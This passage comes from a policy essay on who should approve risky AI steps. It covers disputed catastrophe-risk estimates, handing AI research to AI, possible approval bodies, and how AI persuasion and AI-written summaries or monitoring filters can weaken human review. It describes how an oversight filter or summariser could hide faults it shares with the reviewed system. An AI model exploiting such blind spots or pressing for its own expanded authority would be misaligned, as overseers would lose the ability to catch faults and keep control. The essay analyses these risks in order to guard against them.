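Tucker also suggests that Congress set a specific objective, which still works after the ruling because a president can't change policy as easily by choosing new commissioners. A commissioner who had to apply a published test would find it harder to approve a failing model than one told to weigh "all relevant factors".

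### When nobody can measure the risk

A natural compromise is for elected legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to certify whether a system stays within that limit. This works when people can measure the risk. A city council could decide, without understanding the software, that a housing benefits system may wrongly refuse no more than 1% of eligible claimants. Testers could then check a large sample of its decisions without needing a view on housing policy.

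Having elected bodies set a risk limit and experts apply it works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose Congress bans any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an incident that kills over 50 people. The agency asks three equally qualified experts about a new model. They estimate the chance at 1 in a million, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500.

| How the agency combines the estimates | Chance per year | Result |
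|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle estimate | 1 in 20,000 | Passes |
| Takes the average | About 1 in 1,500 | Fails |
| Takes the highest estimate | 1 in 500 | Fails |

All three methods are defensible, and further testing of the model would not show which one to use. The choice depends on how much the agency should worry that the most pessimistic expert is right. That is a question of how cautious to be with other people's lives, which Congress thought it had already settled. If the commissioners take the middle estimate and announce that the model "meets the statutory standard", they present a political choice to the public as a finding of fact.

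They needn't be dishonest to do this. People who have spent their careers on a technology often care a great deal about whether it goes ahead. Dahl quotes John Kemeny, a mathematician who led the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, as saying that he met distinguished scientists who claimed certainty about things they knew were only small possibilities.

Congress could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what the agency should do when experts disagree. It could put the burden of proof on the developer, say how the agency must combine the estimates, and require it to publish each one with the assumptions behind it. Relying on the highest estimate would give every pessimist a veto, so the agency would have to exclude estimates that were badly reasoned. Experts would have to judge which ones to exclude, so their own caution or optimism would still have some influence.

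When well-reasoned estimates fall on both sides of the legal limit, the agency should admit that it can't tell whether a model meets it. It could publish the estimates and refuse the license unless Congress passes, and the president signs, a resolution allowing the release. Congress wouldn't vote on models that clearly pass or fail. A useful model might be delayed for months, and Congress might still choose badly, but voters would know who had accepted the risk on their behalf.

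## Who should approve steps that affect everyone, such as handing AI research to AI?

If Congress voted to release a disputed model and the model caused a disaster, Americans could vote its members out, but people in Kenya or Brazil could not, even though the disaster might harm them just as badly. This problem is most serious for steps that change how fast AI advances. AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. In a handover of AI research, they would deliberately let AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and train their own successors.

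### Why handing over AI research is different

Unlike an AI system that decides benefits claims, one that does AI research can help build its own successor sooner, and that successor may do the research even better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to build the next generation of AI, and each generation cuts the time needed for the following one by a third. The first four generations would take about 29 months, and in theory all later ones would arrive within about seven more months. Slow experiments or a shortage of chips would presumably break this pattern, but a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law could still act too late to affect most of these generations.

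Faster research could also make competition more dangerous, as Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* explains. Progress now depends heavily on more computing power, so developers must wait for new chips or raise money, and each can be fairly sure that no rival is secretly racing ahead. If AI researchers could progress rapidly on existing chips, developers would lose that reassurance and have more reason to rush. Even without an accident, a developer could gain enormous power by controlling an AI workforce that outperforms millions of top human experts, and safety tests don't address whether one company should hold that much power.

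A developer could in principle take research back from AI, just as a benefits office can take back decisions to refuse claims if it keeps trained caseworkers. But the developer's staff might no longer understand how the newest models work, and the developer would fall behind any competitor that kept using AI to do its research.

There may also be no single moment when anyone approves a handover. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's own view, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does almost everything better than people, so human involvement only slows the business down. Its managers have a strong incentive to step back, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. In an AI laboratory, people might first stop checking code, then stop reviewing experiments, and finally stop choosing the questions. Anyone who wants the public to approve a handover has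 to define in advance which of these changes counts as one.

Some company leaders have spoken against handing control to AI, but none of them can make that promise for a competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, reject a gradual handover of control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

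### How far the handover has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what, so the figure is only a rough guide.

OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

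It isn't clear how much authority that researcher would have. OpenAI says it would work under human supervision, while Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions. In June, OpenAI's leaders wrote that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing", as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports. A system that chose the research questions would take over part of that role.

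The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, the 18 months it might take to pass a law would bring nearly three years' worth of progress at the old pace. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that this figure was uncertain, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

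Neither company needed an outside body's permission for any of this. Anthropic's own policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

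Outsiders will struggle to check either view. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but voters asked to approve a handover would have to decide without seeing the main evidence.

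### Who would decide under each proposal?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Because they asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, they could agree on the statement while disagreeing about who should ever order one.

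In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements would be legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slower progress would give it time to deliberate. But because laws take time, he thought companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

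By November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was proposing a law with "speed limits" on AI. One possible limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, the waits would total only 84 days.

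Anthropic's recent pace supports his criticism. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. At that pace, a model held for 14 days could still help build the next one, but a 90-day wait would usually prevent that if the law applied it to every such model.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed people. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company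 that broke the limits.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. The body could keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but an agreement among three companies does not amount to approval by society.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a stricter condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Neither scientists nor the public could therefore approve it alone. Handing AI research to AI might breach such a ban, since it is one likely route to superintelligence. But the statement doesn't settle how to measure public support. If 70% of Indians were in favor and 60% of Germans were against, each side could claim that the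 public agreed with it.

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either country may develop. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Even if that worked, two governments would be deciding for nearly 200 countries.

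### The case for not slowing down

President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

Competition is the most common reason for refusing to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each player gains by defecting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic argued against pausing alone when it dropped its pause pledge, and again in June. Countries face the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian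 states might then build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a joint slowdown that every side can verify.

A slowdown would also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that slowing down for a year would delay by a year the cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people annually. An additional 500,000 people would die. If the slowdown also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as the reduction was greater than one in 16,000.

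But the extra year reduces the risk only if researchers use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's dangers. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

Developers also have a commercial interest in whether such steps go ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company may profit from its rivals slowing down if it is ahead, or from nobody slowing down if it is behind, so developers should not be the ones to weigh a delayed cure against a greater risk of catastrophe.

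### How could a public approve a handover?

A legislature could ban a handover until it votes to allow one. Voters could then dismiss the members who allowed it. The usual objection is that legislatures are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Without a ban, developers can go ahead while the legislature is still debating. A ban would make them wait for its approval, so its slowness would protect the public.

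A referendum gives every adult a vote, but most voters would have little time to study the subject, and the ballot would have to reduce it to a yes or no. A citizens' assembly includes only perhaps 100 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, but they have time to hear evidence and question experts, and their recommendations can go beyond a yes or no.

Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens studied the ban and recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee then considered the recommendations, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

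An assembly that meets once can't keep up with a technology that changes every month, so a standing panel might suit AI research better. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, also chosen by lottery, pick subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and follow up on the results. Parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them.

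The Democracy Levels framework, proposed by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, helps show how much power such a body has. It ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power has moved from an authority that can act alone to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. Slightly higher, it consults people and then does what it thinks best. At higher levels, the public's decisions bind the authority, and the public gains more control over which questions it considers.

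Public consultation can change how an AI model behaves, as an experiment by Anthropic showed. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants could suggest rules online and vote on one another's suggestions, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a test model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The test model was less biased than a similar one trained on the company's principles, and about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

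This was a serious consultation that slightly changed a real product. But Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use, and it didn't ask whether it should build more capable models. If a panel is to decide on a handover, its refusal has to bind the developer. The developer's promise wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic was free to drop its pause pledge. A legislature could instead require the panel's consent by law.

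### Would democratic approval be good enough?

Most voters know very little about how AI companies do research. An assembly can partly solve this, because its members have time to learn. But they need the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. A law could let them see it under an oath of secrecy and then publish their reasons. They would also need to hear from experts who disagree, since whoever picks the witnesses can influence the result.

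A small assembly may also differ from the public by chance. If organizers picked 150 people at random, the share in favor could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower than in the whole population. A vote of 80 to 70 would therefore be weak evidence of what most people would think after the same discussions. Requiring 100 votes out of 150 would make a mistaken approval much less likely, but a mistaken refusal more likely.

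Approval is harder to settle across nations, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Congress could approve a handover at an American company, and the other 96% would share the risk without having voted for anyone involved. They might not get to use the result, either. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

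Giving each country one vote would be fairer to small countries, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would then count as much as India, with over 1.4 billion. Dictators would also vote in the name of people who can't remove them. Organizers of a 2021 global citizens' assembly on climate change avoided both problems by choosing 100 people from around the world by lottery. A group of 100 people matching the world's population would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. But the climate assembly had no power over governments, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to agree to be bound by one like it.

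A treaty is more realistic, although it would favor countries with bargaining power. Taiwan makes advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them, so both could demand a say in exchange for continued supply. Kenya has much less leverage. A global assembly could still help by publishing what a fair sample of the world's people thought of the treaty, which would make it harder for governments to claim that everyone agreed.

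Majorities can also impose risks on minorities, and with AI they could do so either by approving a handover or by delaying it. Most voters might accept a handover to get cheaper goods while a smaller group lost its livelihood. Or healthy voters might choose a long delay even though some patients will die without new treatments and would gladly accept more risk. Requiring a large majority to approve a handover protects people who oppose it but hurts those patients by making delay more likely.

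Part of the answer is to decide on different uses of AI separately. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to research that improves the capabilities of future models, so a new model could start work on cancer as soon as it was ready. A legislature could likewise limit the automation of AI research while paying for more medical research with existing models. Patients would still miss out on whatever a more capable successor might have discovered, but the delay would harm them less.

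People who aren't born yet can't vote. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't overrule them. An official like this can make sure somebody raises those effects, but she can't ask future people what they want and may defend her own opinions instead.

Still, some guesses about future people's interests are safer than others. A two-year delay would probably matter little to someone born in 2100, whereas a permanent loss of human control could matter more than anything. Future people could also reverse a refusal, but might not be able to reverse a handover. The main objection is that a refusal can have permanent effects too, if a dictatorship goes ahead and uses the resulting AI to dominate everyone else. That possibility makes verified international agreement more urgent, but it doesn't give one country the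 right to accept the risk of a handover on behalf of the others.

A legislature with authority over a developer is entitled to refuse a handover of AI research to AI on its own, because a later legislature can reverse the refusal. To approve one, it should need the agreement of other countries and proof that people could take the research back. Governments may never agree, in which case people would keep control of AI research.

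## Is an approval valid if AI systems influenced the people who gave it?

Before a legislature voted on handing AI research to AI, many voters would probably ask a chatbot what to think. Legislators' staff might use AI to summarize the safety evidence, and by then much of the government might depend on AI for its daily work. The vote could follow every rule even though AI systems had helped shape a decision about their own authority.

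AI can influence an approval by persuading voters or officials, by producing the evidence they read, or, through long use, by changing what people want and what they can still do without it. Lobbying by AI companies is different because people do it. When a chief executive visits a senator, the senator knows whose interests he represents, and lobbying laws can make him disclose the visit. A company that told its chatbot to promote a bill would also be lobbying, though with a more effective tool. AI influence raises a new problem when nobody gave such an instruction, or when outsiders can't find out whether anybody did.

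### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, a set of four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the positions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

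AI seems to have won because it could write more in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Opinions moved further when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at sensing when a persuader had made things up, so a legislator who relies on that sense could be misled.

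Developers can make this problem worse by making AI systems more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, but where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

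The experiment closest to a real public approval concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how short conversations with AI influenced voters' views on this measure and on upcoming national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations moved voters more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained over a month later. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign might differ.

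None of these experiments tested officials deciding whether an AI system should get more authority. A senator has staff, hears from opponents and has to defend her vote, all of which might make her harder to persuade. The researchers also chose which side the AI would argue for, so the results show what people can do with persuasive AI and are no evidence that AI systems seek authority for themselves.

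The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. A single conversation therefore threatens a vote held the next day more than one held a year later, but nobody has yet tested the effect of a year of daily conversations.

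Giving both sides equally good AI wouldn't fully solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could still tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a debate about AI's authority, those companies have a stake in the result.

### When AI produces the evidence

AI can also lead someone to approve a bad system by leaving something out of what she reads, without arguing for the system. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and governments may rely on that figure when they decide whether to slow AI research down. Even if Claude doesn't favor itself, the rating could be wrong because Claude misjudges the same kinds of work every time. People could check for this by rating a random sample themselves.

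AI also filters what Anthropic's staff learn about the company's agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. No team could read all the records, so without the filter people might see even fewer of the important ones. But if the filter consistently ranks one kind of misbehavior too low, the company's leaders could approve more authority for the agents without knowing about it.

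*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements of this automation and of whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping up.

Regulators have started using AI in their own reviews. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool for all its staff, including the scientists who review applications. According to PharmaVoice, then-commissioner Marty Makary said the agency was using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans. Early versions sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. In May 2026 the FDA released version 4.0 and began connecting Elsa to a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of application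 data, so reviewers no longer have to upload each document. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists document generation and data analysis among the new features.

A person at the FDA still decides whether to authorize a device, and there is no public evidence that its AI tool, Elsa, has led to a wrong decision. But Elsa now runs on Google's Gemini, so a reviewer might one day use it to assess a diagnostic system built on the same model.

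*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, had several AI models summarize them, and found that the summaries tended to underrepresent minority views. If the city in the benefits example asked residents whether software should refuse housing claims, the claimants would be a small minority of those who replied. Council members who read only an AI summary of the replies might never learn that the people most affected had objected.

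### A reviewer who relies on the summary

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults when she reads the files herself. Her agency then gives her an AI tool that summarizes the files. In 60% of the cases that contain a fault, she relies on a summary that omits it, so she misses it. In the other 40%, she still reads the file and catches 80% of the faults, so she now catches 32% overall.

Adding another reviewer helps much less than it used to. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and work independently, both miss only one in 25, so together they catch 96%. If both rely on the same bad summaries in the same cases, together they catch about 38%.

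The example is deliberately harsh, because a good summary can improve a reviewer's work. Suppose the tool's summaries always include ordinary faults but never those the tool shares with the system under review. The reviewer still relies on the tool in 60% of cases. Out of 100 faults, 95 are ordinary and five are shared.

| | Ordinary faults caught, out of 95 | Shared faults caught, out of 5 | Total |
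|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| With the tool | 87.4 | 1.6 | 89 |

The agency would see her total rise from 80 to 89 and conclude that the tool works. But she would now miss most of the shared faults, which could include the most dangerous ones. An average improvement therefore isn't enough to show that a tool is safe to use for approvals.

Reviewers will also be under pressure to rely on AI. The Next Web reports that Claude writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. Any agency that receives AI-written applications faster than its staff can read them will have a similar reason to let AI read more of them.

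### When does influence defeat consent?

A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about its risks has not validly consented to those risks. Contract law goes further, because even an innocent false statement can allow a person to cancel a contract if the statement was important enough and led them to agree. This is a useful precedent for AI because applying it wouldn't require settling whether a language model can intend to deceive. The contract usually stands until the person cancels it, and a similar rule makes sense for public approvals. US law, for example, lets the FDA withdraw its approval of a drug if the application contained an untrue statement of an important fact.

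Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers disagree about the details, but on many accounts it bypasses a person's judgment, whereas honest persuasion gives her reasons to assess. When AI makes many claims quickly, its persuasion falls somewhere in between. A person could assess any one claim, but nobody can check 37 in a 14-minute conversation, which was roughly the average for AI in the debate experiments. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, compares political persuasion with the ideal of people yielding only to the "unforced force of the better argument". A method that works about as well with false claims as with true ones doesn't meet that ideal, even if its user tells no lies.

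Dependence on an AI system can make consent invalid even when no one has been tricked or holds a false belief. If a city's benefits office can't work without its AI system, the city council isn't freely agreeing when it renews the contract, however well it understands the choice.

Long use of AI systems can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have in the same way, without noticing. Elster uses this to criticize the idea that an arrangement is just if it satisfies people's wants, since the arrangement may have shaped those wants by taking other options away.

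Suppose that after ten years of automated decisions, 80% of claimants say in a survey that they are happy without caseworkers. Some may have learned that the software treats them better, while others may have stopped wanting a caseworker because there are none left. Elster suggests that a preference learned from experience should survive when the lost option returns, while one formed by adapting to the loss is likely to change back. To tell the difference, the city could offer caseworkers again in one district and see how many claimants choose them. The test is imperfect, since some people might avoid caseworkers only because they had never dealt with one.

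Anthropic has described an early stage of this process among its own engineers. In interviews, many said that they first gave Claude simple tasks and gradually trusted it with harder ones. They kept most design decisions for themselves, but they were delegating more as the models improved and practicing some skills less. Their growing trust may be a sensible response to learning what Claude can do, but an engineer who hasn't designed a system for three years is in a worse position to judge whether Claude should take over design.

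Someone has to decide whether AI's influence on an approval was acceptable, and that person has probably used AI too. If her judgment needs checking, so does the judgment of whoever checks it, and eventually there may be nobody left whom AI hasn't influenced.

This regress can stop for factual questions. An agency can hide known faults in a set of files and count how many its reviewers find. The person counting may use AI every day, but the list of faults is fixed in advance. No such list exists for questions of value, such as whether software should refuse anyone housing support. The city could put such a question to two citizens' assemblies, only one of which uses AI. If both reach the same decision, AI used during the sessions probably didn't determine it. If they disagree, the city will know that the result may have depended on AI, but not which assembly was right.

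### The case that AI can improve a decision

Nobody makes decisions free of influence. Civil servants choose what goes into a minister's briefing, and newspaper editors choose what voters read about. If any influence from AI made an approval invalid, it would make a refusal invalid too, since the people who refused would have used the same chatbots. Any objection must therefore be to particular kinds of AI influence, and some kinds may improve decisions.

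The best-known evidence for this comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 people. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Using these rankings, the system holds a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. Members choose the one they prefer and criticize it, and the system produces revised versions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

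The design of such a system affects whose views count. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers acknowledge that the machine gave minority views too much weight after the round of criticism, whereas ordinary AI summaries tend to give them too little. They add that whoever sets the rule for counting the simulated votes could deliberately amplify minorities, and that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result. An important protection is that their mediator only proposes statements, and the participants decide whether to approve them.

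*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together in their own way. This matters for approvals because agreement can hide a good objection. Claimants who might lose their homes have no duty to find common ground with taxpayers who want a cheaper office.

A newer experiment used AI before the discussion began. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Some answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The participants then formed groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies,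 including police use of live facial recognition.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with the clearest gains where members disagreed. The effect was modest, as a random chatbot group would have had a better discussion than a random video group about 59% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. The researchers measured how well people justified their views and respected objections, which doesn't establish that they reached better conclusions.

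The scores are also AI-generated, because the model behind the chatbot graded the discussions. The researchers compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes the result more credible. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, led both this study and the one on the Habermas Machine, so tests by others would be useful.

The chatbot was meant to be neutral, but its users tended to change their opinions after talking to it, while people in the other groups tended to change theirs after talking to each other. That need not be bad if the chatbot really was neutral. An assembly that uses a chatbot to help it decide about AI's authority should publish the chatbot's instructions and have outsiders test whether it nudges people in one direction.

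*Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's limited time and attention as the remaining obstacle to large-scale deliberation, so it goes further and considers AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could work for minor matters, but it would be circular for an expansion of AI decision authority, since AI systems would be discussing on people's behalf how much AI systems should decide.

### How to protect an approver's judgment

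An approver should get some of the evidence without help from the system under review or a closely related one. Reading every file would be too slow, but a reviewer could read one in ten before she sees its summary. The agency could also hide 50 known faults in files with summaries and 50 in files without. The reviewer in the first example would find about 40 of the faults in the files without summaries but only 16 in the files with them, which would make the problem obvious. Using a different company's AI for the summaries would help too, although models trained on similar data may miss some of the same things.

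Disclosing AI use takes little effort, but it may not make the AI less persuasive. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasiveness, and the voters in the election experiments knew that the AI was trying to persuade them. Disclosure is more useful after an approval has been given. If the approval relied on a summary that left out a serious fault, a court or a later council can trace the mistake only if someone recorded which tool wrote the summary and what material it had processed.

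Approvals that lapse unless someone renews them give people a chance to reconsider. Because AI's effects on opinion fade, big decisions could require two successful votes at least six months apart. This would weaken the effect of a burst of persuasion before the first vote, though a campaign could start again before the second. It would do little if every summary kept omitting the same fault. Delaying a good medical system can also lead to deaths, so legislatures should reserve the two-vote rule for expansions that are hard to reverse.

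An approval that expires protects nobody if refusing to renew it has become impossible. That is a reason to decide before people depend on the system, but at that stage they know little about its effects. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, observing that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The city council could partly avoid this problem by deciding at the start which results would make it refuse renewal, such as the system wrongly rejecting more than 2% of eligible claimants. The council could still change its mind, but it would have to explain in public why a failure it once considered unacceptable no longer mattered.

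The office also has to be able to work without the system if the council refuses to renew it. Trained caseworkers will lose practice if they only approve what the software recommends, so the office could have them decide a random tenth of claims from scratch and switch the system off for one week a year. Some claims would take longer that week, and the council should count that delay among the system's drawbacks. If the office can't get through the week, the council should find out before it votes on renewal, while it still has time to hire and train people.
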